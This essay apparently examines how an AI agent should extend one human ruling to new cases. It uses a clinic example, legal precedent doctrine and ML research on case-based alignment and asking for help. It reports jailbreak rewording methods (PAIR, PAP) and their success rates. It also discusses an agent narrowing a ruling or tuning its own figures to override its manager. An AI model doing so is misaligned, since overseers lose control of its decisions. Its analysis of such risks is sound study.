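At the clinic, the son's second email would count as identical content, and so would the daughter's if she copied his wording. The manager's reason would make the context parallel, because the clinic can't identify either sender. The ambulance crew's request would be neither identical nor parallel, so it would go back to the manager as a question of policy. This is a cautious way to read one ruling, but its weakness is that Meta has to obey the decision and also defines how far it extends and whether extending it is feasible. The bylaws require Meta to disclose publicly how it has responded to each decision, so outsiders can at least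 object.

### One mistaken entry in a matching bank

Meta can also apply its ordinary reviewers' decisions to new cases without anyone considering the context. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case where this went wrong. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground.

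Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment because the cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks hold images that reviewers have already judged. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, compares posts with that hash, and can delete matches automatically. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

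The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason, saying the cartoon broke its rules on inciting violence. When the Board took up the case, Meta accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment.

By then, users had appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon, and 210 of those appeals (98%) had succeeded. The total number of removals is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it. In each successful appeal, a human correctly ruled that the cartoon broke no rules, but the ruling applied to only one copy. None of these rulings removed the cartoon from the bank, so one mistaken decision against it applied to every copy.

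The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry and taken it out. The Board recommended that Meta review a banked image after frequent successful appeals, limit how long such a review takes, and publish error rates for its banks.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first two proposals in part. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of images after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review them again. Staff can also move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal, so corrections spread in the same way as mistakes. Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of its enforcement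 system would mislead.

A matching bank stores an image and the verdict on it, but not the reason for the verdict. It catches only copies of the image, but it treats a copy posted to condemn the image the same as one posted to praise it. Because the reason is missing, nobody looking at the bank could tell that it was wrong. A written summary would preserve more, yet the Oversight Board warns that even its own case summaries have no precedential value.

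The clinic's agent could make the same mistake if its note read only "This patient's appointment date: do not disclose". It would then refuse to tell the patient herself the date. Even if the receptionist told her each time she rang the front desk, the note would stay in place and the agent would refuse her again the following month. An agent that stores rulings should therefore store the question and the reason with the answer, and reopen the ruling whenever a person reverses its result.

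### Retrieving similar decisions

A bank of hashes can't help with a new case that resembles an old one without copying it. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, proposed a method for these cases, which either people or language models can use:

1. *Retrieve.* Software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then picks the past cases nearest to the new one, fifteen of them in the main experiments.
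2. *Select.* A person or a model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as one that doesn't apply.
3. *Decide.* The verdicts in the selected cases determine the verdict in the new one.

Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks. In the first, 35 members of three Reddit forums judged whether moderators should keep or remove comments. In the second, 60 people recruited online rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written guidelines. Language models then did the same tasks. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the relevant group's recorded decision or rating.

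The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with past cases than with guidelines.

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole forum | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic content, but not as its targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic content and been its targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

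Chen and Zhang suggest that cases helped less on AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous material.

They also asked the human participants to look through the past cases and then give their own verdict, even if the selected precedents implied a different one. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. On AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free verdicts were more accurate by 20 points. For most groups, then, people seem to have been better at recognising which old cases were similar than at deciding the new one. The samples were small, and Chen and Zhang did not run this comparison with language models because the full set of precedents would not fit in a single prompt.

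The gains are large partly because the past cases came from the same records as the test cases, so they showed how each group actually decided, including habits that nobody had written down. That is a good reason to give an agent past rulings, but the gains don't show that the agent understands what any of them decided.

A ruling in this system is a verdict on a set of facts, with no reasons. Whoever selects the precedents decides which facts matter, much as Stone thought later courts do. Nothing stops that person or model from choosing an answer first and then selecting the precedents that support it. When a language model judges whether a past case applies, its prompt even includes that case's verdict. A designer could hide the verdict until the model has made its selection.

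Retrieval has its own problems. When Chen and Zhang retrieved only a few cases, often none had the right verdict, so even a perfect selection from them would have failed. Similar wording can also mislead. If the clinic's patient emails to ask for her own appointment date, her message will closely resemble her son's, but the manager's reason for refusing him does not apply to her.

### Collecting rulings in advance

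Software can search thousands of past decisions by Reddit moderators, but the clinic has only one past decision. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed building a collection of decided cases before an AI needs them, and illustrated the process with requests for legal advice.

Feng and colleagues began with 33 "seed" cases, many from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt. In August 2023, they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts looked at several types of possible AI replies, from a flat refusal to specific advice that cites facts, and explained what made each one appropriate or not. For the game company case, the experts wanted to know, among other things, where the company operated, whether any users were children,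 and what data it collected.

GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each case that each changed one of these dimensions. In one version the company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of reply was, and correct any versions that made no sense. Feng and colleagues presented this as a proposal with preliminary examples, so it is not evidence that a repository improves an AI's behaviour.

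The experts' dimensions play the same role as factors in the reason model, and varying one at a time shows which ones change the answer. The clinic's manager could do the same on a small scale. The agent could draft five versions of the son's email, each with one fact changed, and the manager could answer them all in a few minutes.

The rulings are ratings by many people rather than by a single manager, so two members of the public may reject the same reply for incompatible reasons. A numerical rating records neither reason. Feng and colleagues recognise that some cases make weak precedents, for instance because people care little about the outcome or key details are missing.

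### Deciding only what follows a fortiori

Odekerken, Bex and Prakken proposed a more cautious design in 2024. Their decision-support system applies past human decisions only a fortiori, as in the result model, meaning that a new case must support the same outcome at least as strongly as the past case did. It leaves all other cases to a person. Someone must specify in advance which outcome each feature of a case supports, and the system represents a ruling only by its facts and outcome.

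At the clinic, such a system would settle only the daughter's and the stranger's requests. One ruling would therefore save the manager two of five decisions, and each later ruling could save more.

When facts are missing, the system checks whether they could change the outcome. If an unidentified person asks for the appointment date without saying whether she is a daughter or a neighbour, the agent must refuse either way, so it doesn't need to ask. But if the agent doesn't know whether the patient's life is in danger, it should find out, because the answer could change what the ruling requires.

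This system can show exactly which ruling required its answer, unlike an agent that estimates what the manager would probably say. But its answers are only as good as the decisions it relies on. If the manager was wrong to refuse the son, the system will also refuse everyone with a weaker claim. People also decide inconsistently, so two past decisions can require opposite answers to the same new request. A person then has to choose between them.

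### Training on cases instead of detailed rules

Developers can also train a model with cases, so that it doesn't have to look them up later. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about detailed written safety rules before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, suspected that such rules make models rigid. Their example is a teacher who wants a cybersecurity exercise in which students attack a simple website set up for the class. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would forbid it, while a set of examples might show that the target matters.

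They measured harmlessness mainly by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with. They used a standard set of such requests, StrongREJECT, both as written and after two automated methods, PAIR and PAP, had reworded them to get past the model's safeguards. For helpfulness, they measured how often a model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers.

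Jin and colleagues first changed only the instructions that a model received with each request, using either detailed rules or a few simple rules with illustrative cases. Both made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, more vulnerable to PAIR, whose success rate rose from 44% with no safety instructions to 78% with detailed rules and 72% with cases. For Deepthought-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the rate fell from 84% to 56% with detailed rules and 48% with cases. Detailed rules made every model tested less helpful.

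They then trained the models on 500 harmful requests paired with sample answers. One version of the answers contained reasoning based on detailed rules for the relevant type of harm, another contained reasoning based on simple rules and cases, and a third contained only flat refusals.

Finally, Jin and colleagues built their own method, Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment (CADA), which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning with simple rules and cases to guide it, then receives a reward:

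- −1 if it complies with a harmful request
- 0 if it refuses without reasoning
- 1 if it refuses and gives some reasoning

A further penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original model. The table gives the attack success rates, where lower is better.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: as written | PAIR | PAP | Deepthought-8B: as written | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
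| Flat refusals | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Simple rules and cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 0.2% | 20.4% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules in every column, though only slightly against PAIR on Deepthought-8B. Flat refusals protected Deepthought-8B better than CADA did against both kinds of rewording, but Jin and colleagues report that flat refusals also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

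CADA raised the share of harmless requests that both models answered, while ordinary training on cases lowered it. Llama 3 8B went from 88.0% to 89.1% after CADA, and to 85.2% after ordinary training. Deepthought-8B went from 88.8% to 91.2% after CADA, and to 86.6% after ordinary training. Scores on three tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge stayed within 0.3 points of the original models'.

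These results don't isolate the effect of the cases. The version with cases also had much shorter rules, and none of the training versions in the comparison had short rules without cases, so the improvement may come partly from removing the long rules. The main comparisons also didn't include a model that received CADA's reinforcement learning with detailed rules. Both models in the training experiments are small, and a larger one might handle a long list of rules better.

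"Precedents" is also too strong a word for the title. The main text describes the cases as "curated or self-generated" and doesn't identify a person who decided them. The models wrote their own reasoning, and for CADA every training request counted as one to refuse. Any reasoning that came with a refusal earned the full point, whether or not it followed from a case. The paper gives evidence that examples can teach a model a policy, but it doesn't show that a model can follow a human ruling.

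Training a model on real rulings would also make it hard to tell which features of a case the model treated as material, and which of its later answers depend on that case. If the clinic's manager withdrew the ruling about the son, an agent that kept the ruling in a file could delete it, but a developer who had trained a model on it might have to retrain the model.

### Worked examples in developers' own guidance

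AI companies also publish worked examples of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, illustrates many of its principles with sample conversations that contain better and worse replies. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. That discourages the narrowest readings but doesn't specify how far a model should extend a single sample reply to new cases.

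Anthropic gave more direct guidance in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Where the document needs interpreting, Anthropic asks the model to prefer the reading that makes the whole most coherent, taking into account the text and Anthropic's explanations, views about particular cases, and broader intentions. An example is then evidence of what the whole document means and has no holding of its own. This is closer to Dworkin's search for the principles that best justify past decisions than to Goodhart's focus on material facts.

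An agent that read the clinic ruling this way would weigh it alongside what else it knew about the clinic's aims. It would probably see that a rule meant to protect patients should not stop an ambulance crew from learning about an allergy. But it might just as easily conclude that a clinic that cares about families would want the daughter to have the date, even though the manager has already refused her brother.

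## Choosing between a narrow and a broad reading

Suppose the son phones the clinic from a number on file. If the agent reads the ruling as covering only emails from unknown addresses, it may give him the date. If it reads the ruling as covering everybody except the patient, it must refuse. The manager's reply doesn't completely rule out either reading, and lawyers have argued both for generally preferring narrow readings and for generally preferring broad ones.

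### The case for narrow rulings

The American law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for narrow rulings, an approach he calls minimalism. In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword* (1996), he gives a qualified defence of courts that offer only "the narrowest rationale necessary to defend an outcome". He argues that this reduces the work of deciding and makes errors rarer and less serious.

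Like a judge, the clinic's manager saw one set of facts. If refusing the son was a mistake and the ruling covers only him, one patient has to find another lift. If the ruling covers all patient information and everyone the clinic can't identify, the mistake also affects people the manager never thought about, including the ambulance crew.

Minimalist rulings are also shallow, meaning they avoid taking sides on fundamental questions. "We can't confirm who he is" is shallow because it doesn't say whether adult children have any claim to know about a parent's care. Two managers who disagreed about that could both have sent it. In *Testing Minimalism*, Sunstein (2005) adds that minimalists would rather live with uncertainty than settle a difficult question too early.

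All of this advice is for the person who makes a ruling, and the agent is only reading one. If the manager had written "This goes for anyone we can't identify", an agent that applied it only to the son would override the manager's choice of a broad rule. Minimalism supports a narrow reading only when the manager kept the ruling narrow or gave no sign either way.

### The case for broad rulings

A narrow ruling leaves more questions for others to decide. In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) accepts that such rulings can impose "severe decision-making burdens on others" and may well lead to more errors.

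Suppose thirty relatives whom the clinic can't identify write in every month. If the ruling covers only the son, the agent has to judge all thirty requests itself or send them to the manager. A manager who answers thirty questions between other jobs will get some wrong, and may refuse one patient's daughter on Monday and help another's on Thursday. A ruling about everyone the clinic can't identify would treat both families alike. It would also let the receptionist tell relatives in advance that they must prove who they are to get a date.

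Sunstein concludes that a general preference for minimalism is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules, and that we can't choose between them by presumption. An agent that always reads rulings narrowly, or always broadly, would therefore often go wrong. An agent needs to consider how often similar requests will come up, how much they differ, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a lower court may narrow a precedent

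The agent's position is more like a lower court's than the Supreme Court's, because it has to work with a ruling it cannot overrule. *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (Re, 2014) defines narrowing as declining to apply a precedent that the court itself thinks is best read to apply. A court that distinguishes a precedent instead thinks the best reading doesn't cover the new case.

When the son phones, the clinic's agent could either distinguish the ruling or narrow it. It distinguishes the ruling if it gives him the date because it honestly believes that a number on file shows who is calling. It narrows the ruling if it believes that the manager's worry extends to phone calls but reads the ruling as limited to email because it wants to help him.

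Critics of the US Supreme Court call this "stealth overruling". Re replies that it is hardly stealthy, since dissenting judges complain about it in print. He thinks a court that can overrule its own precedents may also narrow them, as long as the new reading is reasonable and fits background legal principles.

Lower courts must meet a further condition to narrow a precedent. In a summary of his later work for SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight*, Re writes that a lower court may narrow a higher court's precedent when it is ambiguous on the point, but that narrowing a clear precedent is generally no more legitimate than overruling it. In *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, Re (2016) argues that the narrower reading must still be reasonable, though it needn't be the most persuasive one. The standard is stricter for lower courts because they have no power to overrule the higher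 court, according to an interview in *Judicature*.

Re's best example is about smartphones. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled fairly categorically that police could search a person they had lawfully arrested. Decades later, some lower courts refused to apply that rule to the contents of a phone, despite a strong argument that it covered them. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court praised courts that had stretched the case law to update it and criticised those that had applied the old rule mechanically.

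Re defends narrowing partly by arguing that when the Supreme Court leaves a point unclear, it invites lower courts to use their own knowledge. That argument is weaker at the clinic, where the manager was unclear because of haste and the agent can ask what was meant. An agent should therefore claim no more freedom to narrow a ruling than Re's conditions allow, and less when it can reach its manager.

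The same goes for what Re calls signals, the informal hints a higher court gives about how lower courts should proceed. He would let a lower court use them to resolve an ambiguity, but not to override a clear ruling. According to a review in Jotwell, Bradley and Grove are stricter and want lower courts to respond only to criticism or narrowing in binding majority opinions. If the manager remarks to a receptionist that the clinic ought to be friendlier to families, Re's approach might let the agent resolve a doubt in the son's favor. The stricter view suits an agent better, because the agent can ask the manager whether the remark was meant to change anything.

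A higher court's silence is an even weaker signal. The federal appeals court in Washington has read *Boumediene v. Bush*, on the rights of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, very narrowly, and several of its judges have openly called the decision wrong. The Supreme Court has not stepped in. Re observes that this silence may excuse the appeals court if its job is to predict what the Supreme Court wants, but not if its job is to treat the decision as authoritative.

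### A narrow reading can be the less cautious one

Whether a narrow reading restrains an agent depends on what the ruling did. Suppose the manager had also told the agent, "You can tell the taxi firm when to collect her."

| Ruling | Read narrowly | Read broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: "Don't tell him" | the agent may disclose more | the agent may disclose less |
| Permission: "You can tell the taxi firm" | the agent may disclose less | the agent may disclose more |

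An agent that reads every ruling narrowly will keep refusing other taxi firms but will give the daughter the date. A designer who wants a cautious agent might therefore tell it to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. This works well for most of the clinic's email, because the agent can correct a refusal the next day but can't take back a date it has sent. The policy also makes it harder for an agent that is eager to please to talk itself into helping.

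Reading permissions narrowly and refusals broadly can endanger patients, as the case of the ambulance crew shows. Suppose the manager has previously let the agent tell a hospital ward about a patient's allergies. The agent reads that permission as covering wards but not ambulances, and it reads the decision to refuse the son as covering all patient information and every caller the clinic can't identify. It refuses the crew for both reasons, and the patient may be given a drug that kills her.

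The policy depends on doing nothing being safe, which was nearly true of the lift but is false of the allergies. It also gives no guidance on orders to act. If the manager has said, "When a patient mentions chest pain, ring the duty doctor," a narrow reading means fewer calls, and it may miss a patient who writes about a tight chest and needs the doctor.

### Acting only where the readings agree

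The agent could also decline to choose a reading. It would follow four steps:

1. List every reading that is consistent with the ruling.
2. Work out what each reading requires for the new request.
3. If they all require the same thing, do it.
4. If they differ, ask the manager, then strike out every reading that gave the wrong answer.

Computer scientists call this agreement rule the enumeration algorithm, and the set of surviving hypotheses the version space. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses the algorithm as one of the basic examples in a theory of learners that may return "I don't know" but must not return a wrong answer. Such a learner succeeds if there is a limit on how many times it returns "I don't know".

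The enumeration algorithm makes a query only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so every answer eliminates at least one of them. If it starts with |H| hypotheses, it makes at most |H| − 1 queries.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there without another regular, the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner can learn to predict every fight after saying "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who only memorised what each group did might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times.

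In the clinic example, the agent starts with the five readings in the table that opened the discussion of the ruling. If the clinic permits whatever a reading doesn't forbid, all five agree only about the son's second email. When the ambulance crew calls, the agent asks the manager, who says, "Tell them." That eliminates the two readings that protect all patient information. When the daughter writes, the agent asks again, and the manager says no. That eliminates the two readings about one particular man. The agent is left with "Do not give the date to anyone the clinic cannot identify", after asking two questions out of a possible four.

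Now a stranger emails to ask what the patient is allergic to, and there is no emergency. The remaining reading covers only dates, so the agent sends the list of allergies. The manager's real policy was to keep all patient information from people the clinic can't identify, except in an emergency. That policy was never among the five readings, and the answer about the crew ruled out every reading that would have kept the allergies private.

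The guarantee in *Knows What It Knows* depends on the true hypothesis being among the hypotheses the agent considers. In law and in clinics, nobody can be sure of that. Even when all the readings the agent has considered agree, the correct reading may be one it missed, and may give a different answer.

The enumeration algorithm also assumes that the answers contain no noise. If the manager would answer the same question differently on different days, the agent has to estimate how often each answer comes up. By the formula Li and colleagues give for a biased coin, the agent needs 185 answers to the same question to get an estimate within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

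### Why many readings mean constant asking

Stone's list gave 756,000 candidate rules for *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Under the agreement rule, an agent that took all of them seriously could ask as many as 755,999 questions, because each answer might eliminate only one rule. It may need fewer, since one answer can eliminate thousands of rules, as *Grant* did.

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum describe a case in which exactly one input in a large set deserves a "yes", and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose the patient has agreed that one of her 32 relatives may have her appointment dates, but the agent doesn't know who it is. Each time a new relative writes, the agent should disclose the dates under one remaining hypothesis and refuse under all the others, so it has to ask. Nearly every answer is a "no", which rules out only the relative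 who wrote. In the worst case the agent asks 31 times, whereas an agent that refused everybody until someone corrected it would make only one mistake.

Sayedi and colleagues therefore let the learner make a few mistakes. When one mistake is allowed, the learner follows the majority if fewer than about √|H| hypotheses are in the minority, and otherwise it asks. Every question then eliminates a large group, and if the learner follows the majority and is wrong, only a small group survives. The table applies their upper limits to Stone's list.

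| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 755,999 |
| 1 | about 1,230 |
| 2 | about 273 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner just follows the majority every time, and each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules.

The saving is very large, but this method counts all mistakes equally, whether the mistake is refusing a lift or withholding allergy information from an ambulance crew. It also ignores how plausible each reading is, so many silly variations could outvote the sensible reading. Finally, the method's learner finds out the right answer after every guess, whereas the clinic's agent may never learn that it guessed wrong.

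### Asking when mistakes can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't afford to learn from its worst mistakes. It deals with *T* requests, one after another. For each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that request, and multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding one altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only by asking. Its regret is:

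- regret = the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout − the agent's chance

They assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, though not necessarily a perfect one. They also assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar requests, which they call local generalization. If *x* is the new request and *x′* is an old one, then:

- | payoff of the mentor's action for *x* − payoff, in *x*, of the mentor's action for *x′* | ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*

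The constant *L* measures how quickly an old answer becomes unreliable as requests differ more from the original. An ambulance crew's request may look much like the son's, since both come from people the clinic can't identify. The assumption holds with a reasonable *L* only if the measure of distance places an emergency far from a lift.

Suppose the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of requests, so that the agent asks a smaller and smaller share of the time. Their first result is that, in the worst case, the agent's expected regret then approaches 1 as *T* grows, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

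The proof places the requests on a line and divides it into sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. With a million requests, 10,000 sections, an *L* of 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least nine-tenths of the sections and can only guess there. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

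Plaut and colleagues escape this by assuming that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that the set is simple enough to learn from. Formally, it must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the requests don't bunch together too much. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the policies can produce. Their algorithm has two parts:

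- It asks now and then at random, and gives more weight to policies that match the mentor's answers. Between questions it picks a policy according to those weights.
- Before acting, it looks for an earlier request on which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks.

With *n* for the number of features that describe a request, and *d* for the dimension of the set of policies, they prove these limits for a choice between two actions:

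- expected regret is at most of the order of (*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*
- the expected number of questions is at most of the order of *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ((*d*/σ) log *T* + *D*^*n*)

Here σ measures how evenly the requests are spread, and *D* is the greatest distance between any two of them. If *D* stays bounded, both the regret and the share of requests that need a question shrink towards zero.

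They may shrink very slowly. For a million requests, the power of *T* in the second limit is 100,000 when one feature describes a request and about 720,000 when ten features do, before multiplying by any other factors. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a clinic's agent will stop asking within the year.

The distance check is useful even without the theorem because it catches the mistake that the agreement rule missed. When the stranger asked for the allergies, the only surviving reading permitted disclosure. If the agent had also looked for a similar request that the manager had approved, it would have found only the ambulance crew's. The stranger had no emergency, so the two requests were far apart, and the agent would have asked the manager.

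Neither method helps when nobody is available to answer. Plaut and colleagues give their agent a mentor who is always available, but a manager may not answer at three in the morning. If the agent waits for the manager before answering the crew, it has in effect refused them.

### Putting costs on the three options

An agent can compare its options by their expected losses. In the case of the phone call from a number on file, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the broad reading, under which it must refuse, and 0.7 to the narrow reading, under which it should disclose. Suppose also that the loss is 10 for a wrongful disclosure, 2 for a wrongful refusal and 1 for asking the manager. All of these figures are invented.

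- Disclosing costs 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.
- Refusing costs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.
- Asking costs 1.0.

The agent asks the manager. If the penalty for asking were above 1.4, perhaps because the manager was in surgery, the agent would refuse instead. Although it thinks disclosure is probably right, it wouldn't disclose in either case, because a wrongful disclosure is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

If *p* is the probability that the broad reading is correct, the expected loss is 10*p* from disclosing and 2(1 − *p*) from refusing. Asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5.

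| Credence in the broad reading | Disclose | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | disclose |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | ask |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | refuse |

Weighing how bad each outcome would be also reduces the effect of an agent's prior beliefs. With these weights, the trusting agent, which was 0.33 confident that it should refuse the call, would have asked instead of giving the son the date.

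The limit of 1.4 applies if the answer is useful only once. If the agent expects five more calls like this one and the manager's answer would settle them all, the limit for asking rises to 8.4, the total loss from refusing all six.

For the ambulance crew, suppose the loss from a wrongful refusal rises to 1,000 and the agent is 90% sure that it should refuse. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from refusing and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from disclosing. With the manager asleep, disclosing is far better than refusing. But the agent might do better still by ringing the ambulance service on its published number to check that the crew is real, which might take a minute. That option has to be added to the calculation before it can be compared with the others.

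### Can an agent calculate its way out of a ruling?

The crew's case sets an uncomfortable precedent, because an agent that is 90% sure it should refuse ends up disclosing on the basis of numbers it chose itself. It could do the same in the son's case. If it lowers its credence in the broad reading from 0.3 to 0.05, disclosing has the lowest expected loss. If it keeps the 0.3 but reduces the loss from a wrongful disclosure from 10 to 3, the expected loss of disclosing is 0.9, which is again lower than that of asking. Neither change would look dishonest to someone reading the figures.

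A ruling with practical authority is supposed to stop the agent from acting on its own view of the merits, but a calculation can bring that view back in. This objection holds even if the agent acts in good faith, since Capps has shown that sincere judges with different priors extend the same precedent differently. It can be answered in at least four ways, each with a drawback.

**The agent should weigh consequences only outside the a fortiori core.** The daughter and the stranger have no better claim than the son, whom the manager refused, so the agent refuses them without weighing consequences. It weighs them only for requests the ruling doesn't settle, like the phone call. Broughton's *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* argues that no model can capture American doctrine if it lets a court modify a higher court's precedent as freely as its own, as the standard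 formal model does. Likewise, the clinic's agent may revise its own guess about phone calls at any time, but not the manager's refusal.

The drawback is that the agent repeats the manager's mistakes throughout the core, even where an exception would do no harm. An agent can also leave the core by finding a new factor, such as the rain the daughter mentioned. But it then has to name the factor, and a manager can spot a weak excuse about rain more easily than a credence that is slightly too low.

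**The agent can fix its reading before the next case arrives.** The written note that guards against switching between Llewellyn's strict and loose views can also fix how likely the agent thinks each reading is and how bad each mistake would be. But the agent then has to commit when it knows least about later cases. If a court had fixed its reading of the 1973 search rule that year, it would have let the police look through anything in a suspect's pockets, including a smartphone. The agent can keep most of the benefit of committing early if it departs from its note only after asking the manager.

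**The agent could report each extension to the manager.** Each evening it would list the requests it decided by going beyond the ruling, with its reasons. This replaces some of the scrutiny that a court gets from dissenting judges. It works well for refusals, which the manager can reverse in the morning, but the manager can't undo a disclosure and can only stop the agent from repeating the mistake. Reports also take time to read and help only if the manager reads them. At Meta, an alert about the Colombian cartoon sat for a month. The agent therefore shouldn't count the manager's silence as approval.

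**Asking the manager to state the scope** does more than the other three, because it replaces the agent's guess with the manager's decision. If the manager writes "That goes for anyone we can't identify, whatever they want to know", the agent no longer has to estimate how likely the ruling is to cover the daughter or the stranger. Similarly, SCOTUSblog notes that when the Supreme Court states a clear rule, lower courts cannot legitimately narrow it.

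Besides taking a minute of the manager's time, the agent is asking for a decision about people who haven't written yet, which minimalists warn against. A hurried "yes, everyone" would shut out the ambulance crew. Concrete examples reduce that risk, especially if the agent always includes one in which a refusal could do serious harm. It might write, "Does this apply to anyone we can't identify, or just to him? Would a call from a number on file be enough? And if an ambulance crew needs her allergies at night, what should I do?" The manager would need longer to answer that than the original question. If the reply counted as 3 on the scale used above, asking would be worthwhile once it had saved three later questions, or the first time an ambulance crew rang while the manager was asleep.
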